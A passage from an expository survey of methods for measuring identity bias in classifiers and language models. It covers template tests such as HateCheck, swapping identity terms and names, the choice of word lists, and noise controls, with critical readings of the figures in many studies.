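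Individual and group measures can diverge even on the same kind of output. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) compared Qwen3 with and without its reasoning step on 5,000 examples each from the census data and COMPAS. With reasoning, disagreement within swapped pairs rose from 0.021 to 0.079 on the census data and from 0.029 to 0.069 on COMPAS, while the demographic parity gap fell from 0.012 to 0.006 on the census data and from 0.010 to 0.001 on COMPAS. Changes in opposite directions would produce this pattern, because they cancel in the parity gap but still count as disagreements. Some of the changes may be unrelated to identity, since a model that reasons before answering can reach different conclusions from the same input.

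## Template tests that hold every other word fixed

A template is a sentence with a slot for an identity term, such as "We are a group of [IDENTITY]". The evaluator fills the slot with each group's term in turn, so every group appears in the same sentences. If the correct label is also the same for every group, the context difference is zero by design, and any gap in error rates must come from the identity terms.

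Swapping identity terms in real comments keeps the language people actually use, but the altered comment may be nonsense or need a different label. Templates largely avoid these problems, though their sentences are short and artificial.

In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services on 25,738 sentence pairs built from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 pairs built from real social media posts. Each pair compared a term for a marginalized group with a term for a dominant one. The average score differences varied more in the real posts, probably because the identity term interacts with the words around it. In both sets, the strongest result was that every service gave higher hate scores to sentences with terms for LGBTQIA+ people than to their counterparts. Another drawback of the real posts was that 85% of those containing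 the relevant terms were hateful. That left few harmless posts to test for false positives, whereas a template writer can produce as many harmless sentences as the test needs.

### How HateCheck works

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known template test for hate speech. Its 29 parts each test one ability. Eighteen contain hateful sentences, such as threats, insults and hate phrased as a question. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die" or a quotation that the writer condemns. The researchers chose the parts after reviewing earlier work and interviewing 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate. In the templates, [IDENTITY] is replaced with terms for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

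Five trained annotators labeled each sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the sentence and every other sentence made from the same template, which left 3,728 sentences. This check should catch asymmetric pairs, where a template is hateful about one group but harmless about another.

Röttger and colleagues compared accuracy on the 421 templates that all seven groups share. A BERT classifier trained on one collection of tweets was right on 34.9% of the sentences about women and on 69% to 74% of those about each of the other six groups. A second BERT classifier, trained on different tweets, was least accurate on sentences about disabled people (37.1%), followed by those about women (52.3%). The two classifiers have the same architecture, so the difference probably comes from the training data.

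Two commercial systems treated the groups much more equally. Google's Perspective was right on about 80% of the sentences for every group, and SiftNinja was right on 23% to 28%. Equal accuracy can mean little, however, because SiftNinja flagged almost nothing. A classifier that never flags anything would be right on 22.8% of the sentences about every group, since 96 of the 421 templates are harmless.

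### The same sentences, four language models

In September 2026, Wenchang Wang and Yue Song tested four language models from Chinese companies on HateCheck for *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. They asked each model to label a sentence as hateful or non-hateful and give a brief reason.

Their main measure is a group's excess error. Let $e_g(t)$ be 1 if the model gets template $t$ wrong for group $g$ and 0 if it gets it right. On each template, the measure compares the group with the average of the other six:

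$$d_g(t) = e_g(t) - \frac{1}{6} \sum_{g' \neq g} e_{g'}(t)$$

The group's excess error is the mean of $d_g(t)$ over all templates. Like IU, $d_g(t)$ compares one version with the mean of the others, but it has no absolute value and uses errors instead of probabilities. Suppose a model misses a hateful sentence only when it is about women. On that template, $d_g(t)$ is 1 for women and −1/6 for each other group. Unlike IU, a positive excess error therefore identifies the group that the model serves worse, and computing it separately for hateful and harmless templates shows whether the problem is missed abuse or wrongful flagging.

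Opposite effects can cancel in a signed average, so Wang and Song also count the hateful templates that a model classifies differently depending on which of the seven groups is named.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates with mixed verdicts | Excess misses, women (points) | Excess misses, immigrants (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | +8.3 | +2.9 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | +4.4 | +0.8 |
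| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | +0.6 | −0.2 |

Balanced accuracy does not reveal the problem. DeepSeek has the highest balanced accuracy but the second-largest gap for women, and MiniMax has the lowest accuracy but the smallest gap.

The share of mixed verdicts is one minus prediction consistency. It is higher than the flip rate because, when verdicts are mixed, the decision differs in only some of the 21 possible pairs of versions. If one of the seven versions is the exception, the decision differs in 6 pairs, and if they split three against four, it differs in 12. Hy4's 10.5% therefore corresponds to a flip rate between 3% and 6%.

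The percentages represent small numbers of templates. Of the 325 hateful templates, Hy4 gave mixed verdicts on 34, and on 30 of those it missed the version about women. DeepSeek gave mixed verdicts on 20 and missed the version about women on 16 of those. Random variation in a model's answers cannot explain why the misses are concentrated on women, because it would spread them over all the groups, but it could explain MiniMax's three mixed templates.

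The 95% confidence interval for Hy4's excess, 5.4 to 11.2 points, is probably too narrow because it treats every template as independent evidence. Some HateCheck templates are misspelled copies of others, and when Hy4 missed a statement, it often missed the misspelled copy too. Nine of its 32 misses about women involved altered spelling. Even so, the misses covered 13 of HateCheck's 18 hateful parts, so the gap does not depend on one type of sentence.

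### What the models gave as reasons

Hy4 labeled "I really can't stand women like you" non-hateful, describing it as "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". It labeled the same sentence about trans people hateful, on the grounds that it targeted them for their gender identity. Wang and Song searched the models' reasons for set phrases to measure how often this happened. In 22 of its 30 templates, Hy4 explained the miss by treating the statement as personal or denying that it targeted a group, but cited the group's protected status in its reason for at least one other version. The same contrast appeared in 9 of DeepSeek's 16 templates and 4 of GLM's 6.

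A model's stated reason may not reflect how it reached the verdict, and Wang and Song treat the reasons only as the models' stated criteria. Those criteria can be reasonable. DeepSeek labeled "I really am just going to murder that woman" non-hateful because the threat did not target her as a member of a group. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, whereas "that trans person" mentions a trait that the speaker could have left out, which suggests that the trait is the motive. Some of these pairs may therefore be asymmetric, even though the annotators agreed on the labels. But this argument doesn't apply to "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also missed.

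One possible explanation was that the models were not applying HateCheck's definition of hate speech. Wang and Song therefore added that definition, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, to the prompt and repeated the test. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6. Neither change is statistically significant. The definition clearly did not close Hy4's gap, but the results are too imprecise to rule out an effect. The interval for DeepSeek's change runs from a fall of 4.1 points, nearly the whole gap, to a rise of 0.5.

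The definition did have a clear effect on results for immigrants. It mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 missed 13 sentences that it had caught before, on the grounds that the definition did not list immigrants. HateCheck counts immigrants under national origin, so Hy4 applied the definition more narrowly than HateCheck does.

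### False positives that came from the test set

Across all of HateCheck, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the 96 harmless templates that all the groups share, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points (interval 0.2 to 7.8), equivalent to three or four templates.

Most of the larger gap came from reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. HateCheck includes sentences with these slurs for some groups but not others. GLM flagged 8 of the 19 sentences with a reclaimed slur for Black people, but only about 5% of the other harmless sentences about Black people. Those 8 were most of its 13 false positives for that group.

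This is a group disparity with little or no term effect. GLM rarely flagged sentences because of the words "Black people", but the harmless sentences about Black people included a difficult kind that most other groups' sentences did not. Hartmann and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Google's moderation service. It had very high false positive rates for texts about Muslims, yet inserting terms for Muslims did not raise its scores much. They suggest that the service was reacting to related words such as "Islam".

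The mix of examples in a test set can distort group measures even when none of them contain slurs. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, tested a classifier that predicts occupations from biographies. When they repeated some test examples so that each occupation had as many women as men, a measure related to equalized odds fell from 2.27 to 0.23 for the same classifier.

Matching the templates explains GLM's disparity, but people who use reclaimed slurs still have harmless comments flagged, and the swap test leaves those comments out. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extended the test to ten more languages, dropped reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalents.

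In Röttger and colleagues' original test, all four classifiers labeled fewer than 40% of the reclaimed slurs correctly. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven more recent systems on identical sentences about 125 groups. According to a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation system treated slurs as harmful even in positive sentences, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment.

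### Templates for implicit hate

HateCheck's hateful sentences are mostly blunt. *When to Invoke* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead studied implicit hate speech, which conveys hostility indirectly. It took sentences from three existing datasets and replaced the group's name with a slot, as in "[ENTITY] should not be allowed to live here". Language models then estimated the probability that each version was hateful.

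Let $p_{nk}$ be the probability for sentence $n$ with group $k$ in the slot, and $p_{n0}$ the probability for the template with the slot unfilled. The effect of naming the group is $\sigma_{nk} = p_{nk} - p_{n0}$. With $N$ sentences and $K$ groups, the two measures are

$$\mathrm{SFV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \mathrm{Var}_k(\sigma_{nk}), \qquad \mathrm{EFD} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \mathrm{Var}_n(\sigma_{nk})$$

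The first, sentence fairness variance, measures how much the score changes between groups within a sentence. It equals the variance of the scores, because $p_{n0}$ is the same for every group and subtracting it has no effect. It is a squared quantity, so its square root is what is comparable with IU or the swap gap.

The second, entity fairness dispersion, measures how much the effect of naming a given group varies from sentence to sentence. A low value is not evidence that a model treats the groups alike. If naming one group raised the score of every sentence by the same 0.3, that group's dispersion would be zero despite the bias.

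Ren and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, two older language models, in combination with several BERT-type classifiers. For GPT-3.5, the sentence variance on tweets from extremist accounts was between 0.112 and 0.120, so scores typically lay about 0.34 from their sentence's average, a very large distance on a scale from 0 to 1. On a dataset of machine-written statements, the typical distance was about 0.2.

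It is unclear how much of this variation is unfair. Implicit hate often relies on a stereotype about one group, so a sentence that is hateful about immigrants may not be hateful when the identity term is changed to "white people". HateCheck's annotators checked each version of each template, but the variance counts every difference as unfair without such a check.

Ren and colleagues also propose a repair, which cut the sentence variance to about 0.00007. This result is almost meaningless. Their prompt shows the model all the versions together, tells it to keep the probabilities within 0.02 of each other, and tells it to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 in turn so that they are not identical. Three equal scores with those offsets have a variance of

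$$\frac{0.01^2 + 0^2 + 0.01^2}{3} = 0.000067$$

The repaired score therefore shows only that the models followed the instruction, not that they would judge a single comment more fairly. The experiment also did not measure whether the models could still tell hateful sentences from harmless ones.

### Does the wording of the template matter?

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) found in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* that rewording a template without changing its meaning often changes the test result substantially. If the test measures a model's reaction to identity terms, such rewording should have little effect. The researchers reworded published templates by hand, for example changing "[NAME] is a [ADJECTIVE] [IDENTITY]" to "[NAME] can be described as a [ADJECTIVE] [IDENTITY]", and kept the versions that a majority of expert reviewers accepted.

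For a toxicity classifier, rewording the templates reduced the total gap in false positive rates between identity terms by 25% and raised the gap in false negative rates by 127%. For a sentiment classifier, 13 of the 40 reworded templates led to a different conclusion about gender bias than the original wording did.

Both results are less damaging than they first appear. A single template supplied about 95% of the toxicity sentences, so the figures mainly show what happens when a test depends on one sentence. In the sentiment test, most of the 13 changes were in whether the difference was significant. The male versions scored significantly more positive in 28 of the 40 reworded templates, and the female versions in only one. Taken together, the templates left little doubt about the direction of the bias, even though a single template was unreliable.

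Rewording can also change which model looks fairest. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022), Selvam, Dev and colleagues used sentences with a pronoun that could refer to either of two people, such as one in which an engineer tells a client that "he" must pay on time. They measured the flip rate, which is how often a model's answer about whom the pronoun meant changed when "he" became "she". One model had a lower flip rate than another on the original sentences but a higher one after the researchers added a harmless clause such as "who just returned from the beach". A model that handles grammar poorly may change its answer for reasons unrelated to gender, and the flip rate includes those changes too.

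More recent language models are still sensitive to wording, but less than the raw figures suggest. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models about 200 stereotypes in five equivalent ways, and the answer changed with the wording in 17.1% of cases. Some of those answers would have changed anyway. In a matched comparison, answers changed in 10.5% of cases across three different wordings and in 6.3% across three identical requests. The ranking of the models stayed mostly the same across wordings. It was less stable when the researchers changed the task itself, for example from agreeing with a statement to choosing between two, which reversed the order of 9 of the 28 pairs of models.

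Gan and colleagues also tested using many templates as a remedy. With 200 answers per model from a single template, the bias score differed from the score for all the templates by 10.6 percentage points on average. Spreading the 200 answers at random over many templates reduced the error to 1.9 points. By this standard, HateCheck's hundreds of templates are much more reliable than the handful that Seshadri and colleagues criticized.

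Other recent tests suggest that rewording affects the size of a bias more than whether it exists. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) found that a difference in how six models treated demographic groups persisted under three alternative wordings. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that natural paraphrases roughly halved the measured differences between groups without changing the conclusion, though it examined models' internal representations rather than their predictions.

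A newer concern is that language models may recognize a bias test and show less bias on it. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) reports that models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt drew attention to gender or to testing. If HateCheck has the same effect, its results understate the bias in ordinary use. But *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reworded a bias test in four ways and found that neither of the two models it examined showed less bias on the original wording. The rewording mainly affected refusals, which in one case rose from 10% to 61%.

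Templates may also hide bias because they show a model one group at a time. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) found that models that looked nearly neutral in that format often strongly favored one group when they had to choose between two. This matters more for a system that chooses between job applicants than for a moderation system, which normally judges one comment at a time.

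Shared templates have another limitation that rewording can't fix, which is that people insult different groups in different ways. Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024), in *GPT-HateCheck*, point out that a template like "All [IDENTITY] are stupid" misses themes such as criminality in hate against immigrants and sexuality in hate against trans people. They used GPT-3.5 to write a more varied set of 4,731 test sentences, which exposed weaknesses that HateCheck had missed in a strong classifier. But each group has its own sentences in this set, so if a classifier misses more of those about immigrants, the reason may again be the context and not the word "immigrants".

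## Experiments that vary the identity vocabulary

Two evaluators can test the same classifier with the same formula and get very different scores because they use different identity vocabularies. To build a vocabulary, an evaluator chooses which groups to compare, which words stand for each group, and whether those words name the group outright, like "Black", or only suggest it, like a first name. The vocabulary also determines which texts enter the test, because a text without a listed term has nothing to swap. These choices are hard to separate in practice, since adding a word also adds the texts that contain it.

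### Which groups to compare

For the five sentences in the worked example ("Some people are gay" and its variants), the average IU depends heavily on which identity terms are compared, even though the classifier and its scores stay the same. The average is 0.36 for all five terms and 0.22 for the three religions. With only two terms, it ranges from 0.02 for "straight" and "Christian" to 0.96 for "gay" and "straight".

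The choice of groups can also decide whether a repair seems to work. Garg and colleagues published the scores of three repaired networks on the same sentences, from which these average IUs follow:

| Groups compared | Ordinary | Augmentation | Blindness | Logit pairing, weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay, straight | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Jewish, Muslim | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Christian, Jewish, Muslim | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
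| All five | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Blindness, which replaces every listed term with one placeholder, removes the difference between "gay" and "straight" and halves the average IU for all five terms. But when only the three religions are tested, it raises average IU from 0.22 to 0.30, because "Christian" was not on the training list and so was not replaced. This example uses only one sentence, so it can't show how common such reversals are, but it does show that an evaluator who tests religion and one who tests sexual orientation can reach opposite conclusions about whether blindness helps.

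### Terms outside the training list

Garg and colleagues deliberately left "Christian" off their list of identity terms. They randomly split the single-word terms into 35 for training and 12 for testing. They also added three two-word terms to the evaluation because blindness could not handle them. The table shows the average swap gap on harmless comments.

| Model | Training terms | Held-out terms |
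|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, weight 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, weight 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Logit pairing, weight 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 |

A developer who tested blindness on the training terms would report a perfect score, although the network's sensitivity to other terms had hardly changed. Strong logit pairing removed 99% of the gap on the training terms and 16% on the held-out terms. The figures support Garg and colleagues' conclusion that logit pairing generalizes better than blindness, but the improvement is small. A variant that applied the penalty only to harmless comments had a held-out gap of 0.095, slightly larger than the gap with no repair. Differences of this size could be chance, even though each figure is an average over ten training runs.

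The way the network represents words may explain why the repair doesn't spread. A neural network stores each word as a list of numbers, and cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. Strong logit pairing raised the average similarity between identity terms from 0.25 to 0.87, so the network came to treat them almost as synonyms. Training would have had little effect on the numbers for words that it never swapped.

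Logit pairing also changed the toxicity scores of the terms themselves. Scored on their own, identity terms averaged 0.12 in the paired network, while the placeholder scored 0.54 in the blind one. A harmless word outside the list probably scores low, close to the paired terms but far from the placeholder. This may be why pairing gave "Christian" about the same score as the other four terms.

The ordinary network provides the most direct evidence that the score depends on the list. It had not been repaired, and the terms were divided at random, yet its swap gap was 0.140 with the training terms and 0.091 with the held-out terms. On toxic comments, the gaps were 0.241 and 0.071. The gap was larger on toxic comments than on harmless ones with the training terms, but smaller with the held-out terms. The terms may not fully explain these differences, because comments that contain different terms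 also differ in other ways.

### Pronouns in place of 222 words

To test what happens when a developer knows only part of the vocabulary, Wang and colleagues cut their gender lists from 222 words each to "he", "his" and "him" for men and "she" and "her" for women.

They used the short list for two tasks. In the first, they estimated how strongly a model's prediction relied on the listed words and checked whether heavy reliance was associated with high individual unfairness. In the second, they trained models with a penalty for relying on those words. Detecting unfairness with the short list worked about as well as with the full list. Training with the short list reduced bias slightly less than training with the full list but preserved accuracy better.

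These results are encouraging for developers, but they don't show that individual unfairness is insensitive to the vocabulary, because Wang and colleagues still computed every fairness score with all 222 words per gender. To measure that sensitivity, they would have had to swap only the pronouns, recompute the average IU and compare the two values.

The second task resembles a held-out test because the penalty covered five words and the evaluation covered hundreds, but it is easier than the test Garg and colleagues ran. Pronouns are among the most common words in English, so they probably account for many of the identity terms in the test comments. A stricter version would use only comments that contain words such as "sister" or "husband" and no pronouns.

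### Lists taken from earlier studies

Few evaluators write a vocabulary from scratch. Wang and colleagues derived part of theirs from a 2017 study of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Researchers who measure bias in embeddings choose "seed" words for each group and check, for example, whether the words for women are closer to words about family than the words for men are.

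In *Bad Seeds* (2021), Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 seed lists from 18 highly cited papers and argued that the lists can distort the result. The original code was not public, so van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the experiments from the published description in *[Re] Badder Seeds* and reproduced most of the findings.

One experiment measured how close the average of a list of words for women is to the word "unpleasantness". Six published lists, all labelled "female", produced very different results in the same embeddings. This is less surprising given how much the lists differ. One consists of basic words such as "woman", "she" and "daughter". Another includes "nun", "widow", "witch" and "governess", and a third lists stereotypically female jobs such as "nurse" and "secretary".

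Names were a weak signal in these experiments. Van der Togt and colleagues ranked the whole vocabulary along the direction that separates two lists of words, then measured how far apart the lists were in that ranking on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for male and female relatives scored 0.968. Lists of names for black and white people scored extremely low, partly because some names appeared on both lists.

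How researchers pair the words also matters. One common method matches each word for women with one for men, such as "she" with "he". When researchers shuffled the pairs, the method still picked out words about gender but no longer separated male from female, and it ranked "she" and "his" next to each other.

These results come from word embeddings, not classifiers, so they don't show how much an average IU would change with another list. The reproduction also found that one of the original patterns varied between text collections. More similar seed lists usually gave a weaker signal, but in a collection of book reviews, one of the two measures of signal strength showed little or no such relationship. The warning about reusing lists also applies to swap tests, because a list can be used in published work for years without anyone checking that it suits the texts at hand.

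### Words with other meanings

A longer vocabulary contains more words that do not always refer to a group, such as "black" in "a black car". Garg and colleagues list this among the problems they left open.

Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, compiled one of the broader vocabularies, with words for age, disability, race, nationality, gender and religion. The replacements came largely from a thesaurus of opposites. The disability list includes "alcohol" and "help", as well as "police", which becomes "civilian", and "problems", which becomes "solutions". In the religion list, "god" becomes "devil" and "holy" becomes "unholy".

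Lohia used this vocabulary on film reviews, which the classifier labels as positive or not. With one word changed at a time, 2.46% of the reviews with disability terms had at least one version with a different label. An unknown part of that figure has nothing to do with disability, because some changes alter the reviewer's opinion. For example, changing "This film has problems" to "This film has solutions" removes a complaint, so a good classifier should change its answer.

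Short lists of unambiguous words avoid such errors but miss many of the ways people refer to groups. An evaluator can estimate how many errors a longer list introduces by reading a random sample of the swapped texts and counting those in which the word did not refer to the group.

### Texts with several identity terms

Changing one word at a time can make a sentence inconsistent when it refers to the same person twice. "He and his friends are amazing" becomes "She and his friends are amazing", where "she" and "his" refer to different people. Garg and colleagues' swap has a similar limitation because it replaces every occurrence of one term but leaves other words for the same group unchanged. A comment about "Jewish" customs may become one about "Christian" customs and still mention Jews.

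Lohia's method changes the terms both separately and in combination. "She is going to church" produces three versions, with "He", with "temple", and with both. The flip rate in this study is the share of original texts for which at least one version gets a different label:

| Data | One term at a time | Separately and in combination |
|---|---|---|
| Online comments | 3.11% | 4.38% |
| Film reviews | 2.90% | 4.73% |
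| Text messages (spam or not) | 0.36% | 0.65% |

The second method includes every version from the first and adds more, so by this definition its rate can never be lower. Lohia nonetheless takes the higher rates as evidence that the second method finds more bias. A text with three terms and one replacement for each has three versions under the first method and seven under the second. If each version had an independent 1% chance of changing the label for any reason, the rates would be 3.0% and 6.8%. The share of individual versions that change the label would be a fairer comparison.

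A second experiment avoids this problem by using the same test throughout. Lohia retrained the classifier of online comments on swapped copies that had changed its answer, then measured the flip rate with one term changed at a time. The rate fell from 3.13% to 2.75% after training on copies with one change, and to 2.40% after training on a set that included combinations of changes. The ordering was the same for film reviews and text messages. Combinations therefore seem to help in training, although including them also adds more copies to train on.

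Testing combinations of identity terms matters when the effect of one term depends on another. Suppose a classifier gives a comment a toxicity score of 0.10 when it mentions a white man, 0.15 for a white woman, 0.20 for a Black man and 0.50 for a Black woman. Starting from the white man, changing only the gender adds 0.05 and changing only the race adds 0.10, but changing both adds 0.40. An evaluator who made only the two separate changes would miss most of the effect. Wang and colleagues' scores do not cover such cases, because each comparison stays within one category.

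### Gender words and names in emergency triage

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) examined the choice between explicit and implied signals. They asked five language models to judge how urgently emergency patients needed care, on a scale from 1 (resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The 9,368 patient descriptions came from a Boston hospital's records, which contain no names, so the researchers added first names from pools of 20 for each combination of gender and four racial or ethnic groups.

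The main swap changed "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "DeShawn, 59-year-old male" and left the symptoms, vital signs and medications unchanged. Twenty-two descriptions of conditions specific to one sex had no swapped version, which left 9,346 pairs. The table gives the share of pairs whose two versions received different urgency levels. The ratio is the number of those pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level, divided by the number in which the man did.

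| Model | Flip rate | Ratio, women to men | Flip rate without name, age or gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews treat removing name, age and gender as a remedy, and conclude that it lowered the flip rate for GPT and Gemini but not for the others. A simpler interpretation is that the last column measures random variation between runs, because the two descriptions in a pair should be identical once those details are gone and the pronouns are neutral. If so, nearly all of DeepSeek's and Mistral's flips in the main test could be noise, but most of Gemini's could not. The estimate is rough, because a description without the patient's age is harder to judge and may produce less stable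 answers.

The researchers measured noise directly only for Gemini, which changed its answer on 2 of 499 repeated descriptions (0.4%). The last column suggests that this rate does not apply to the other models.

Noise can't explain the direction of DeepSeek's flips, because noise should affect women and men equally. The woman got the less urgent level in 8.2% of all pairs and the man in 3.8%, a net disadvantage for women of 4.4 percentage points. The ratio between the two, 2.15, has a 95% confidence interval of 1.90 to 2.44, and it fell to 1.00 when the descriptions no longer identified the patient.

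Two group measures gave little sign of this. DeepSeek placed similar shares of women and men in the two most urgent levels; the difference was 2.4 points, within the 5-point limit the researchers had set in advance. At each urgency level, the hospital had admitted almost the same share of women and men.

### Separating the name from the gender

Young and Matthews then repeated the test on Gemini and DeepSeek with partial changes. One version changed only the gender words, giving "Keisha, 59-year-old male". Another replaced only the name with a different one from the same pool, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah".

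| Change | Gemini, flip rate | Gemini, ratio | DeepSeek, flip rate | DeepSeek, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and gender words | 11.7% | 1.34 | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Gender words only | 19.2% | 1.00 | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name only, same gender and race | 18.5% | 0.82 | 9.9% | 1.02 |
| Name and gender removed, age kept | 18.0% | 0.95 | 12.9% | 1.25 |

For DeepSeek, changing the gender words alone put women at a net disadvantage of 2.4 points, a little over half the 4.4 points from the full swap. An evaluator whose vocabulary contained only explicit gender words would have found the bias but underestimated it. The gap may arise because the name adds to the gender signal, or because a mismatch such as "Keisha, 59-year-old male" weakens it. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by repeating the gender swap on descriptions with no name.

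Surprisingly, changing one part of the description altered more of Gemini's answers than changing both. Young and Matthews suggest that a name that matches the stated gender stabilizes the model's judgement, but a switch between hosting services seems a more likely explanation. They ran the main Gemini test through one service and the partial changes through another, and compared each new answer with the answer to the original description. The 28,038 new Gemini answers are exactly three per pair, so they do not seem to have rerun the originals on the second service.

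Differences between the two services would then add flips to every partial change. This is consistent with all three rates lying between 18.0% and 19.2%, whatever the researchers changed. The noise test would not have detected the problem, because both of its runs used the same service. Young and Matthews acknowledge the change of service as a limitation, but still conclude that Gemini's bias arises only from the combination of name and gender. The data do not support that conclusion. The DeepSeek runs all used the same service, so their results are more reliable.

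The patient's name and gender could also have produced DeepSeek's remaining ratio of 1.25 in the last row. Young and Matthews attribute it to the patient's age, but they compared the anonymous descriptions with originals that still stated the name and gender.

Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek's flip rate to 57.5% and lowered its ratio to 1.35. The net disadvantage for women roughly doubled, from 4.4 to 8.6 points, even though the ratio fell. The ratio fell because flips in both directions increased so much. An instruction to ignore demographics raised Mistral's flip rate from 12.7% to 34.3% and GPT's from 9.9% to 38.1%. Without a test on identical descriptions under the same instructions, nobody can tell how much of these increases was noise.

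### Why a swap within a group is the right control

Changing "Keisha" to "DeShawn" changes the gender that the name suggests, but it also changes the word itself. A model may respond to the word because it is rare, belongs to a celebrity, or suggests an age or social class. Changing "Keisha" to "Aaliyah" also changes the word but keeps the suggested gender and race the same. If both swaps alter the predictions equally often, the first provides no evidence that the model responds to gender.

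This control is particularly important for individual unfairness and the swap gap because both use absolute differences. Suppose three women's names give a text scores of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, and three men's names give the same three scores. The average score is the same for both groups, but the mean absolute difference between the scores for a woman's name and a man's name is 0.09. The mean absolute difference between the scores for two different women's names is 0.13, so the variation comes from the names and not from gender.

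Prabhakaran and colleagues' toxicity classifier had this kind of variation. It gave different scores to "I hate Rihanna" and the same sentence about Katy Perry or Taylor Swift, although all three are women. Celebrity names probably vary more in their effect than ordinary first names do, so an evaluator who picked one celebrity for each gender could find a bias in either direction.

In the triage test, DeepSeek's flip rate was 9.9% for name swaps within a group and 12.0% for the full swap. The difference of 2.1 points is smaller than the net disadvantage of 4.4 points because bias in a noisy model adds flips against women but also prevents some flips against men, which partly offsets the increase in the total. The evaluator therefore needs both the within-group control and a measure that records the direction of the flips.

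Running the same input twice is a weaker control than swapping names within a group. It measures only random variation between runs, while the swap also includes the effect of replacing a word. The replacement must come from the same pool as the original name, and the evaluator should change as many words as in the swap between groups.

For explicit identity terms, the closest equivalent is a synonym. An evaluator can compare how much the prediction changes when "Black people" is replaced with "white people" and when it is replaced with "African Americans". This control is less clean because two terms for the same group often have different connotations, and a model may have good reason to treat them differently. Still, a large difference between synonyms means that the result depends on which one the evaluator listed.

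### Which texts enter the test

Changing the vocabulary also changes which comments are in the test set. If pronouns were the only gender terms, "Her husband is late" would count as a comment about women. With the full list, Wang and colleagues would exclude it because it mentions both women and men. "My sister is late" would be included only with the full list.

Results can differ between texts even when the terms stay the same. Garg and colleagues tested augmentation with the same 35 training terms on real comments and on artificial sentences. Augmentation slightly reduced the swap gap on harmless real comments but increased it from 0.180 to 0.226 on harmless artificial sentences.

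The triage results varied just as much with the patient's complaint. DeepSeek's ratio was 2.15 overall, 1.45 among psychiatric patients, and 9.10 among patients with chest pain, where there were 91 flips against women and 10 against men. A word list that happened to include more descriptions of chest pain would therefore make the same model look far more biased.

Group measures have the same problem, since evaluators often use the identity terms to decide which texts belong to which group. When Orgad and Belinkov balanced women and men in their occupation test by repeating examples, a measure related to calibration fell from 1.94 to 0.74. When they removed examples instead, it rose to 9.15. If individual and group unfairness agree more closely after an evaluator changes the vocabulary, the new mix of texts may be the reason.

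### Checking a result against other lists

An evaluator's first step is to publish the complete vocabulary, including each word's replacement and the rule for excluding texts. Readers can see from Lohia's tables that "police" counts as a disability term. Young and Matthews give the size of each name pool but not the names, so readers can't check whether the pools differ in other ways, such as how common the names are.

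Results for each term, reported with the number of texts and the direction of the change, are also useful because they would show whether one word, such as "gay" in the five sentences, accounts for most of the average change. Some of these results will be unreliable because the samples are small, so an evaluator should report their uncertainty and avoid reading much into the most extreme one.

A developer who plans to repair a model should set aside some identity terms from every group before training begins. Garg and colleagues' random split is a good example, though the result of a single split depends on which terms were held out. Several random splits would show how much the held-out score varies.

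Finally, the evaluator can recompute the score with other lists, such as random halves of the vocabulary or a list from another study. Keeping the texts fixed isolates the effect of the words. If the same model has the lowest average IU each time, its lead does not depend on one list. A second calculation can keep the terms fixed and change the texts. Wang and colleagues found consistent rankings on new comments, but they used the same vocabulary for both samples, so their result does not show whether the rankings depend on the list.

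## Repeated-run experiments that separate identity effects from noise

A language model can give different answers to the same text on different runs. A swap test counts these random changes together with any that the identity term causes. Testing more texts does not average out the random changes, because IU, the swap gap and the flip rate all ignore direction. A random rise of 0.05 and a random fall of 0.05 both add to the total.

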